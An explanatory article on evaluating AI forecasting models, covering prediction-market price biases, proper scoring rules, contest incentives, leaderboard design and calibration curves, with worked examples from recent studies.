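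Suppose a program buys every favourite. If it buys 1,000 contracts at $0.95 and each has a 96% chance of paying out, it spends $950, receives about $960 and makes about $10, winning about 96% of its bets. A program that buys 1,000 contracts at $0.05, each with a 3% chance of paying out, spends $50, receives about $30 and loses about $20, winning about 3% of its bets. Both programs choose contracts by price alone, without any information about the events. If they were two AI models on a leaderboard, the first would look better on win rate, profit and return only because it bought high-priced contracts and the second bought low-priced ones.

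### Weather contracts in the last hours

The profit also depends on the bias being there. *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) covers contracts on the daily high temperature in ten cities from December 2025 to July 2026. Each city usually has 7 to 11 contracts per day, one for each temperature range, and exactly one of them pays out.

Two days ahead, longshots were overpriced by about one percentage point, as usual. In the last twelve hours before the day's peak temperature, favourites were overpriced too, and by much more. Six hours before the peak, contracts priced between 0.75 and 0.95 paid out about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. Someone who pays $0.85 for a contract with a 75% chance of paying out loses 12% on average, so the program that buys every favourite would have lost heavily at that point while winning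 three bets in four.

Qiu and Qiu then simulated betting against the overpriced contracts in July, using data they had kept out of the earlier analysis. They bought No whenever a Yes contract cost between $0.75 and $0.95 in the last twelve hours. These bets won only 20.7% of the time but returned 51% after fees. The simulation covered just 184 bets of $10 each, at average traded prices and with no bid-ask spread. The confidence interval for the return runs from about 2% to 103%, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

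They also bought No whenever a Yes contract cost $0.10 or less, between 30 and 48 hours ahead. Those No contracts cost about $0.90 or more, so these were bets on favourites. The rule won 97.8% of its 11,924 bets and lost 0.23% of the money. The sample had only 310 city-days in July, which means many of the bets must be repeat purchases of the same contract at different hours, and there are far fewer independent results than bets.

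This evidence covers one kind of contract on one exchange, and Kalshi's weather contracts showed the usual bias in the data that Bürgi and colleagues used. Still, a trader would have had to know which of the two situations applied.

### Is exploiting the bias a skill?

A defender of profit as a measure could reply that finding and using a bias is a skill like any other. This is partly right, because the price doesn't reflect that 95-cent contracts pay out 96% of the time. Someone who discovered this before it was published, checked that it held after fees and found the right markets for it did real work.

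But the bias is information about prices, and it is the same for every event with the same price. Suppose there are 20 contracts at $0.95, of which 15 have a 99% chance of paying out and 5 have an 87% chance. The average is 96%, so a program that uses only the bias buys all 20 and has an expected return of about 1%. A forecaster who can tell the two groups apart buys the 15, for an expected return of 4.2%, and can also buy No on the other 5, paying 5 cents for contracts with an expected value of 13 cents. The program can't help a customer who wants to know whether a particular bill will pass or a particular company will fail, because it uses no information about the individual events beyond their prices.

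The skill doesn't seem to pay much either. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the tenth of accounts with the strongest habit of buying favourites earned 0.25% on their favourites the next month, while other accounts earned 0.88%. On Kalshi, the 2.6% gain from posting offers on contracts at 50 cents and over had a standard deviation of 33% per contract. Bürgi and colleagues think traders may not have competed this gain away because of the risk, the small sums they can place at good prices, and ignorance of the bias, though an AI that can search for their paper need not be ignorant of it.

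A fair test could therefore correct the market price for the known bias and use the corrected price as the reference. If past 95-cent contracts paid out 96% of the time, a forecaster would have to be more accurate than a forecast of 0.96 to show skill at predicting events. The correction has to come from earlier data on the same kind of market, and it may not help much. Qiu and Qiu fitted a correction to their weather-market prices from December to May and applied it to July. The corrected prices were slightly more accurate than the raw ones, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

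## What do the Brier score and the log score reward?

Comparing a forecaster with any reference, such as a raw or corrected market price, requires a score for each forecast. A formula calculates the score from the probability the forecaster gave and whether the event happened. The formula is useful if the forecaster gets the best score, on average, by giving the probability it believes.

The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper scoring rules. Under such a rule, forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the Brier score in 1950, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952.

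### Why honesty pays

Suppose an event has true probability π and the forecaster says p. The Brier penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so on average

expected Brier score = π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = (p − π)² + π(1 − π)

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the same proof. The forecast has no effect on the second term, and the first term is zero only when p = π. If π is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 or 0.9, and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

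If a forecaster puts its own belief into the formula in place of π, it will expect no other report to score better than that belief. The formula therefore gives forecasters a reason to be honest and, over many questions, gives better scores to those whose beliefs are closer to the truth.

For the log score, the average is

expected log score = −π ln p − (1 − π) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is (p − π) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below π and positive when it is above, so the curve falls until p reaches π and rises afterward. With π at 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9. The forecasts 0.5 and 0.9 tie under the Brier score, but the more cautious 0.5 does better under the log score. A forecast of 1 has an infinite expected score, because there is a 30% chance of the outcome that the forecaster called impossible.

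### Scores that reward something else

Squaring the error in the Brier score matters because the plain distance between forecast and outcome, |p − x|, rewards dishonest forecasts. Its expected value is π + p(1 − 2π), a straight line in p, so a forecast of 0 or 1 always minimizes it. If π is 0.7, the honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.30. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) notes that absolute error is the right penalty for getting people to report a median. The median of a yes-or-no outcome is whichever answer is more likely.

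Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters can't raise their expected accuracy by misreporting a probability, but they don't lower it either if the reported probability stays on the same side of 50%. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

Small changes can also spoil a good scoring rule. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of AI agents' forecasts and reasoning, reports accuracy, Brier and log scores. On multiple-choice questions it records only the chosen answer and the confidence c in that answer. The Brier penalty is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. Once a model has chosen an answer, it does best to state its confidence honestly, but it can lower its expected penalty by choosing an unlikely answer. Suppose a model gives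 four options probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Choosing the likeliest option with a confidence of 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.24, while choosing the least likely with a confidence of 0.1 has an expected penalty of 0.09. A model that always chose the least plausible answer with a confidence of 0 would get an almost perfect Brier score. A reader who also checked its accuracy would notice the problem, because its answers would almost always be wrong.

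Subtracting another forecaster's score is safe because nothing in the forecaster's own report can change it, so the edge over the market is proper if the underlying score is. Dividing by another score can reward misreporting. Suppose a test divides each Brier score by the score of a fixed reference forecast of 0.2. The divisor is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so a given error counts 16 times as much when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes 0.30 would get the best expected score by reporting 0.026. Meteorologists' skill scores divide averages over many forecasts, which is much less harmful. Gneiting and Raftery say that these scores are still generally improper, although Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting fades as independent forecasts accumulate.

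The same problem occurs when developers use scores to train AI models. In a common training method called GRPO, a model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's difference from that average by the spread of scores within the group. Suppose the right forecast is 0.2 and the model's answers scatter closely around it. Their Brier scores will vary four times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, so dividing by the spread makes events that happen count a quarter as much as they should. This pushes the model toward a forecast of about 0.06.

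*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the general formula for this shift. In its experiments, dividing by the spread made the models' probabilities worse but hardly changed how often their top answer was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

### One curve behind every proper score

There are infinitely many proper scores, and they share one construction. It is easiest to see with rewards, which are losses with the sign reversed. Draw any curve G that bends upward over the probabilities from 0 to 1, like a hanging chain. When a forecaster reports p, draw the straight line that touches the curve at p. The forecaster's reward is the height of that line at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. In symbols, with G′(p) for the slope at p,

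reward if the event happens = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

reward if it doesn't = G(p) − pG′(p)

The average reward is the height of the line at π, because a straight line averages its two ends in proportion. Every such line lies below the curve except at the point where it touches, so the forecaster does best with the line that touches at π, which means reporting π. The average cost of reporting p instead is the gap at π between the curve and the line. Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence:

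cost of misreporting = G(π) − G(p) − G′(p)(π − p)

For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p) and the gap is (p − π)². For the log score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and the gap is

π ln(π/p) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − p))

which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Accuracy comes from a V-shaped curve with two straight arms. All reports on the same side of 0.5 share one line, which is why accuracy can't tell them apart.

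Conversely, every proper score comes from such a curve, apart from some technical conditions. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy found the general form in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes, and Hendrickson and Buehler extended it in 1971. Leonard Savage, also in 1971, gave the version for probabilities that statisticians usually cite, and Gneiting and Raftery later proved a more general theorem with a simpler proof. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same curves also yield betting strategies.

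### Brier or log?

The two scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong:

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.810 | 2.303 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 4.605 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.908 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

If an event happens, the scores for forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 differ by 0.018 under the Brier score and by 2.3 under the log score. The two rules still differ after averaging over the possible outcomes. If an event has a 1% chance, forecasting 0.001 instead of 0.01 worsens the expected Brier score by as much as forecasting 0.509 instead of 0.5 for a fair coin. Under the log score, the equivalent forecast for the coin is 0.583.

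The two scores can therefore rank forecasters differently. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 11%. The first has the better expected Brier score because 0.1% is closer to 5%. The second has the better expected log score, which is 0.023 worse than a forecast of 5% would get, compared with 0.148 worse for the first. Both scores are proper, so both would rank a forecaster who knew the chance was 5% and reported it ahead of these two, but propriety alone doesn't determine which of two wrong forecasts is worse.

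One way to choose between the scores is to consider how people will use the forecasts. For example, fruit growers can pay to protect their crops from frost. If protection costs c dollars for every dollar of fruit it would save, a grower should pay for it when the chance of frost is above c. If the true chance is 0.05 and the forecast is 0.01, a grower with c = 0.03 leaves the crop unprotected and loses an extra 2 cents per dollar of fruit on average. Growers with c below 0.01 or above 0.05 make the right decision anyway.

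If growers are spread evenly over all values of c from 0 to 1, their average extra loss is (π − p)²/2, which is half the expected Brier penalty for misreporting. Weighting each grower by 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the log score's penalty instead, so a grower with c = 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one with c = 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery trace this way of comparing scores to Mark Schervish's 1989 work.

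The Brier score is therefore a sensible default when nobody knows which decisions will depend on the forecasts, or when the choices are close to even. The log score suits cheap precautions against rare disasters, where the choice to act depends on whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly recommends the log score when avoiding catastrophic false confidence matters most.

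### Limits on the log score

The log score's penalty has no upper limit, so a single forecast of 0 for an event that happens makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts were. That may be fair to a forecaster who claims certainty, but it's awkward for a test in which an AI model may write "0" as shorthand for "very unlikely". Test designers usually impose a limit, and its details affect forecasters' incentives.

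If the log score formula replaces any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome with 0.001, exaggerating can lower a forecaster's expected penalty. A forecaster who is 99.8% sure expects a penalty of 0.0144 from reporting that probability. Reporting 1 instead brings a penalty of 0 when right and 6.9 when wrong, for an average of 0.0138. The AlphaBet paper by Ye and colleagues acknowledges that a log score with such a floor is not exactly proper. It's better to move the forecast itself into a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 before scoring. A forecast of 1 then counts as 0.999, so claiming certainty gains nothing, although the score can no longer distinguish between forecasts beyond the limits.

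Mistakes in the answer key are another reason to limit how close forecasts can get to 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool determined the outcomes. If 2% of answers are wrong at random, an event with a 0.1% chance has about a 2.1% chance of being recorded as a yes. A forecaster who correctly says 0.001 then scores about 0.044 worse on average under the log score than one who says 0.021, but only 0.0004 worse under the Brier score. For questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Paleka and colleagues calculated that the best limits at a 2% error rate are 0.038 and 0.962. The average gain from these limits is under 0.001, so they matter mainly for sets with many near-certain questions.

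### Training on different proper scores

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether the choice of score matters in training. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions from news events, changing only the score used as the reward. They then tested each copy on 965 other questions, limiting all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999.

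| Reward used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 |
| Log score | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 |
| Score weighted toward decisions near 0.5 | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The models trained on the Brier score and the log score each did best on the score they were trained on, but the differences are very small. Turtel and colleagues trained one model for each reward. When they repeated the Brier and log runs with three random starting points, the small differences in overall performance changed from run to run. The last row differs by more. Its reward gives little weight to decisions at very high or very low thresholds, and about 72% of the test questions resolved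 to no, so a model might well need practice with low probabilities. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since it rests on one run.

### When only first place counts

The proofs assume that the forecaster wants the best average score, which is a different aim from finishing first. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and one event. One believes the event has a 0.8 chance of happening and expects the other to say 0.9. If she honestly says 0.8, she wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 0.95, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Her expected Brier score gets worse by 0.0225, but that doesn't matter to her if only the winner gets a prize.

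Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that people who care about beating a rival should typically push their probabilities toward 0 or 1. Well-calibrated forecasters who do this will look overconfident, and anyone who uses their forecasts has to correct for the exaggeration. Andrew Landgraf planned his entry around his rivals when he won the 2017 college basketball contest on the data-science site Kaggle. He modelled both the games and what the other contestants would probably submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

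A long contest doesn't always remove the incentive to exaggerate, even though luck averages out. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proved that weak contestants may still exaggerate to get a more variable score, while a contestant who is far ahead should move their forecasts toward the others'.

Suppose one forecaster, the leader, knows that each of 100 independent events has a 60% chance, and everyone else says 0.5. If the leader honestly says 0.6, at least 56 events must happen for the leader to win on the Brier score, and the chance of that is 82%. If the leader says 0.55, 53 events are enough, and the chance rises to 94%. Monroe and colleagues' proof covers a case where the true probability is 0.9, there are at least 32 events, and the leader does better by saying 0.7 than by staying close to 0.9. The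 gain is tiny, since an honest leader would almost always win anyway, but the forecasts are off by 0.2. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if both have a chance of winning and neither is too sure what the other will say.

Exaggerated forecasts are more likely to finish first when the questions share a cause. In a toy example by Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin flip decides whether every question in a set has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of resolving yes. The honest forecast for each question is 0.5, which gets a log score of 0.69 (lower is better). A forecaster who always says 2/3 scores about 0.64 if the chance is two-thirds and 0.87 if it is one-third, for a worse average of 0.75. But on a long list of questions, either this forecaster or a rival who always says 1/3 will almost certainly beat the honest one. A presidential election can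 have the same effect on a year of questions about politics and the economy.

This affects AI leaderboards even if no developer tries to game them. Among dozens of models, some will happen to lean the way the year turned out, and the top one probably owes part of its rank to this luck. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models bet consistently on one version of the future, partly because their forecasts aren't very consistent with each other. The risk is greater where developers enter their own bots, as in the Metaculus tournament, because a developer can choose the strategy with the best chance of coming first.

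### Prizes by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if its result depends only on the forecasts and outcomes. A set of yes-or-no events can turn out in only so many ways, and each way has one winner. A forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest ones must lead to the same results as the honest one. Their remedy is to add chance. With n forecasters and one event, forecaster i wins the prize with probability

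1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − the average R of the others)

where R is 1 minus the Brier score. The formula builds on *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), in which Kilgour and Gerchak paid each forecaster its score relative to the average of the others. A forecaster can change only its own R, so the most honest report also gives the best chance of the prize. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, saying 0.8 gives the first forecaster a 50.5% chance by her own estimate, and saying 0.95 lowers it to 49.4%.

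A lottery on one event barely favours the better forecaster. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 0.7% for a field of 274 bots like Metaculus's in summer 2026. Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest holding a lottery for every event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Counting lotteries won can also rank all the forecasters.

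Making contestants exactly honest requires a much longer contest. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo and colleagues (2021) calculated that the number of events required grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of contestants. For 274 bots, that means on the order of 1,500 questions. They also found methods whose requirement grows only with log n, but these make contestants only approximately honest.

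The lottery also needs a score with a lower and an upper limit, so that each forecaster's chance of winning stays between 0 and 1. The Brier score has both limits, but the ordinary log score doesn't. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no contest that makes honest forecasting the best strategy can reliably favour the forecasters with the best log scores.

A leaderboard that picked its winner partly by lottery would be hard to explain to the public. Organisers who pay developers can instead pay each one in proportion to its average score, without ranking them. This makes honest forecasting the best strategy again, but it costs more and attracts less publicity than one big prize. For leaderboards without prizes, Paleka and colleagues suggest testing each system over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that a model that bet everything on one election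 would have to be lucky several times.

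## What does a calibration curve show, and what does it leave out?

A Brier or log score measures how large a forecaster's errors are, but not what kind they are. An overconfident forecaster and one who knows very little can get the same score, although only overconfidence can be fixed with simple arithmetic. A calibration curve, which meteorologists call a reliability diagram, helps tell them apart by showing whether events happen as often as the forecaster says they will.

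### Building the curve

Suppose a forecaster answers 20 questions, using only the probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A calibration curve groups these forecasts by value and shows how often the events in each group happened.

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

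A calibration curve plots each forecast on the horizontal axis against the share of events given that forecast that happened on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.1 is above the diagonal and the point for 0.9 is below it, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal. This is the usual shape of overconfidence, because the forecasts are too close to 0 and 1. An underconfident forecaster's curve is steeper than the diagonal.

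Expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of forecasts. In the example it is (10 × 0.10 + 5 × 0 + 5 × 0.10) / 20 = 0.075. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses the name "estimated calibration error" instead, because the number always comes from a limited sample.

Forecasters use many different probabilities, so testers usually sort forecasts into ranges called bins, often ten, each 0.1 wide. They then compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of that bin's events that happened.

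### Perfect calibration without information

In the town where it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster who says 0.30 every morning has a calibration curve with one point, which lies on the diagonal. The forecaster who says 0.80 on the wetter days and 0.10 on the others has two points, also on the diagonal. Both have an expected calibration error of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.11.

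Forecasters can improve their calibration by discarding information. Nine of the 20 events in the table happened. If the forecaster had said 0.45 every time, its expected calibration error would have fallen from 0.075 to zero, but its Brier score would have worsened from 0.1875 to 0.2475. Expected calibration error is therefore not a proper score, and a developer who trained a model to minimise it could end up with one that only predicts base rates.

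### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In 1973, Murphy showed that the Brier score contains calibration as one of three parts. Let group k hold a share wₖ of the forecasts, all equal to pₖ, and let fₖ be the share of its events that happened. The earlier formula for the expected Brier score, with fₖ in place of the true probability, gives the group's average penalty as (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). With Σ meaning a sum over all the groups, the whole Brier score is

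Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)

Call the base rate b. The average of fₖ is b, and the average of fₖ² is b² plus the variance of fₖ, so the second sum equals b(1 − b) − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)². That gives

Brier score = b(1 − b) + Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)²

The three terms are uncertainty, squared calibration error and resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate. Squared calibration error uses the same gaps as the curve but squares them, so large gaps count for more. Resolution is high when events happen at very different rates across the forecaster's groups. In the 20-question example, the Brier score is 0.2475 + 0.0075 − 0.0675 = 0.1875. A forecaster beats the base rate only if its resolution is larger than its squared calibration error.

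Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gets the same parts by comparing three scores. The forecaster scored 0.1875. It would have scored 0.18 if it had said 0.2 instead of 0.1 and 0.8 instead of 0.9, matching how often the events happened. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.2475. Squared calibration error is 0.1875 minus 0.18, and resolution is 0.2475 minus 0.18.

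Siegert's method also works for other scores. In the example, miscalibration worsens the log score by 0.033 and resolution improves it by 0.145. Miscalibration cancels 23% of the benefit of resolution, compared with 11% under the Brier score, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

### Two real cases

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. The instructions told the models to be calibrated. Claude Opus 4.5 did best:

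| Average forecast | Number of forecasts | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.054 | 36 | 0.194 |
| 0.151 | 32 | 0.188 |
| 0.248 | 42 | 0.333 |
| 0.359 | 31 | 0.355 |
| 0.439 | 36 | 0.333 |
| 0.566 | 34 | 0.353 |
| 0.641 | 29 | 0.724 |
| 0.751 | 24 | 0.542 |
| 0.854 | 16 | 0.688 |
| 0.946 | 20 | 0.700 |

The model was overconfident at both ends. Events it put at about 5% happened 19% of the time, and events it put at about 95% happened 70% of the time. Its expected calibration error was 0.120. Murphy's decomposition, calculated from these bins, gives 0.241 (uncertainty) + 0.020 (reliability) − 0.034 (resolution) = 0.227, which matches the Brier score that Nel reports. Always forecasting the base rate of 0.40 would have scored about 0.241, only 0.014 worse than the model. With the same resolution and perfect calibration, the model would have beaten the base rate by 0.034.

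Nel's curve for GPT-5.2 looks far worse. Forecasts in its top bin averaged 96%, but only 34% of those events happened. That curve is probably wrong, though. Nel asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and for its confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions. If those numbers were its confidence in yes, it answered yes almost every time and should have been right about 40% of the time, because only 40% of the events happened. Yet 65% of its answers were correct. Nel also reports that 28% of its answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong, so about 72% were right. GPT-5.2 most likely stated its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, and Nel's scoring counted a confident no as a confident yes. The model still seems overconfident, but by much less than the curve suggests.

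The split also helps when comparing scores on different sets of questions. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions with no search or other context. A Claude Opus model (version unspecified) had a Brier score of 0.207 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024, whose answers it might have remembered from training, and 0.193 on questions that resolved from mid-2025 onward. Uncertainty fell by more than the score did, from 0.233 to 0.215, because the newer questions were easier for anyone who knew the base rate. The model's squared calibration error improved from 0.023 to 0.012, but its resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, so its lead over the base rate shrank slightly, from 0.026 to 0.022.

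### Foresight Arena

The split can also show where an edge over the market comes from. On the same questions, uncertainty is the same for the forecaster and the market, so it cancels:

edge = (forecaster's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's squared calibration error − forecaster's)

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov of Devnull, a small company in Dubai, designed Foresight Arena around this formula. Each round has about seven yes-or-no Polymarket questions, chosen for heavy recent trading. All the models get the same instructions and tools, including web search and the market's price history. Before the deadline, each model publishes a coded fingerprint of its forecasts on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can secretly edit. It reveals the forecasts only afterward, so models can't copy each other or change their answers. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov plan to run 50 rounds, or about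 350 questions per model.

The first results, from April 2026, are simulated. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov state that the model names in their tables are placeholders and that live results will follow, although their conclusion describes a live evaluation. They also write that a forecaster guessing at random is about 40 standard errors behind the market, but their table implies about seven.

In the simulation, three of the forecasters base their probabilities on each event's true probability, which is available in the program. Two others base theirs on the market price plus random errors. Uncertainty is 0.250 for all of them.

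| Simulated forecaster | Based on | Squared calibration error | Resolution | Sum of the parts | Reported Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Claude Opus 4.5" | True probability | 0.0107 | 0.0653 | 0.1954 | 0.1945 |
| "GPT-5.2" | True probability | 0.0123 | 0.0635 | 0.1988 | 0.1954 |
| "Gemini 3 Pro" | True probability | 0.0051 | 0.0587 | 0.1964 | 0.1960 |
| Market | n/a | 0.0079 | 0.0581 | 0.1998 | 0.1995 |
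| "Grok 4.1" | Market price | 0.0086 | 0.0585 | 0.2001 | 0.2010 |
| "GLM-4.7" | Market price | 0.0063 | 0.0477 | 0.2086 | 0.2072 |

The forecaster labelled GLM-4.7 is slightly better calibrated than the market but has the worst score of the five, because its resolution is 0.0104 lower than the market's. The one labelled Claude Opus 4.5 has the best score despite being less well calibrated than the market, because its resolution is 0.0072 higher. Ranking by calibration alone could therefore put a forecaster with little information near the top, though these results are not evidence about the real models.

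The small differences in calibration may also be luck. With 350 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a squared calibration error of about 0.005 on average, because events rarely happen in exactly the expected proportions. The scores labelled Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.7 are close to that, and the market's is not far above it.

### The choice of bins

The parts in the table don't add up exactly to the reported scores because Murphy's formula assumes that all the forecasts in a group are the same. Suppose that in the 20-question example, the ten forecasts of 0.1 were instead five of 0.05, for events that never happened, and five of 0.15, for events of which two happened. If the bins are 0.2 wide, all ten fall into one bin, the table stays the same, and the parts still add up to 0.1875. But the actual Brier score is 0.1788, because the forecaster correctly rated some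 of those events likelier than others, which the wide bin hides.

With bins 0.1 wide, the two kinds of forecast fall into separate bins and the parts add up to 0.1788. The expected calibration error rises from 0.075 to 0.100, although the forecasts are the same. Events forecast at 0.15 happened 40% of the time and events forecast at 0.05 never happened, and these errors partly cancelled out in the wide bin.

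Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that the missing amount is the variance of the forecasts within each bin minus twice their covariance with the outcomes, averaged over all the forecasts. In the example, that is 0.00125 − 0.01 = −0.00875. For 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, they found that the three traditional parts overstated the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that the variance within bins limits their own discrepancy, which they put at no more than about 0.002, but this leaves out the covariance. The discrepancy for the forecaster labelled GPT-5.2 is 0.0034. That is enough to rank it behind the one labelled Gemini 3 Pro on the sum of the parts, although it is ahead on the actual score.

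Very narrow bins don't solve the problem. If every forecast has its own bin, each bin's observed frequency is 0 or 1. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, squared calibration error then equals the Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, whatever the forecasts were.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) proposes setting the bins from the data. The method assumes that events with higher forecasts should happen at least as often as events with lower ones. Where the observed share falls as forecasts rise, it merges neighbouring groups until the share no longer falls. Applied to Nel's ten bins for Claude Opus 4.5, it leaves a curve with roughly three levels. Events happened about 19% of the time when the forecast was below 0.2, about 34% of the time between 0.2 and 0.6, and about 66% of the time above 0.6. The model could sort questions into unlikely,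 uncertain and likely, but its finer distinctions seem to have carried little information.

Expected calibration error also depends on the number of questions. If Claude Opus 4.5 had made the same 300 forecasts with perfect calibration, luck alone would have produced an error of about 0.06. Its actual error was 0.120, well above that, so its overconfidence is probably real. But with only 50 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would average roughly 0.14, which is higher than Claude's error here. Errors from tests of different sizes therefore aren't comparable.

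Luck affects individual bins even more. In the bin with an average forecast of 0.641, 21 of 29 events happened when about 19 would be expected, which is no reason to think the model is underconfident there. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the top bin, where 14 of 20 events happened. If those events were independent and really had a 94.6% chance, 14 or fewer would happen only about once in 2,000 tries.

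### Can calibration penalise good forecasts?

Paleka and colleagues argue that a forecaster can know more than another and still be less well calibrated. In their example, 100 cardinals choose one of their number as pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 becomes pope. A second forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 cardinals 0.5% each, and one of the front-runners wins. The second forecaster clearly knew more, but its expected calibration error is about 0.01 instead of zero, because one in five of its 10% forecasts came true and none of its 0.5% forecasts did.

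The Brier score correctly ranks the forecaster who picked front-runners (0.0085) ahead of the one who gave every cardinal a 1% chance (0.0099), and so does the log score (0.032 against 0.056). Calibration error would not rank the better forecaster ahead even over many conclaves. In a single conclave, the bin of five cardinals given a 10% chance each can only show 0% or 20%, because at most one of them can become pope. That gap would close over many conclaves if the forecasts were right, but the better forecaster would then only match the one who says 1% every time, since the best possible calibration error is zero and the base rate already achieves it.

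### Correcting overconfidence

The curve is most useful for finding and correcting a consistent bias. A common correction, Platt scaling, takes the odds p/(1 − p), raises them to a power a, multiplies them by a constant and converts the result back into a probability. With the constant set to 1, a = 0.5 changes a forecast of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) to 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). A power above 1 moves forecasts closer to 0 or 1.

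The right power depends on the model and the questions. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system averaged several forecasts for each question, and pushing the averages toward 0 and 1 made them more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried the same kind of correction, with a power of √3, on other averaged forecasts, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Even a single model may need different corrections for different subjects. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a model that tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database that ForecastBench uses for questions about temperatures at French weather stations. The paper therefore fits a separate adjustment for each source.

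A developer has to fit the correction to past questions and test it on new ones. Otherwise the correction will partly fit luck, such as the 21 events that happened instead of 19 in one bin of Nel's data. Leaving out one forecast at a time isn't enough if the model forecast the same question on several dates, because the question's answer is still in the fitting data through its other forecasts.

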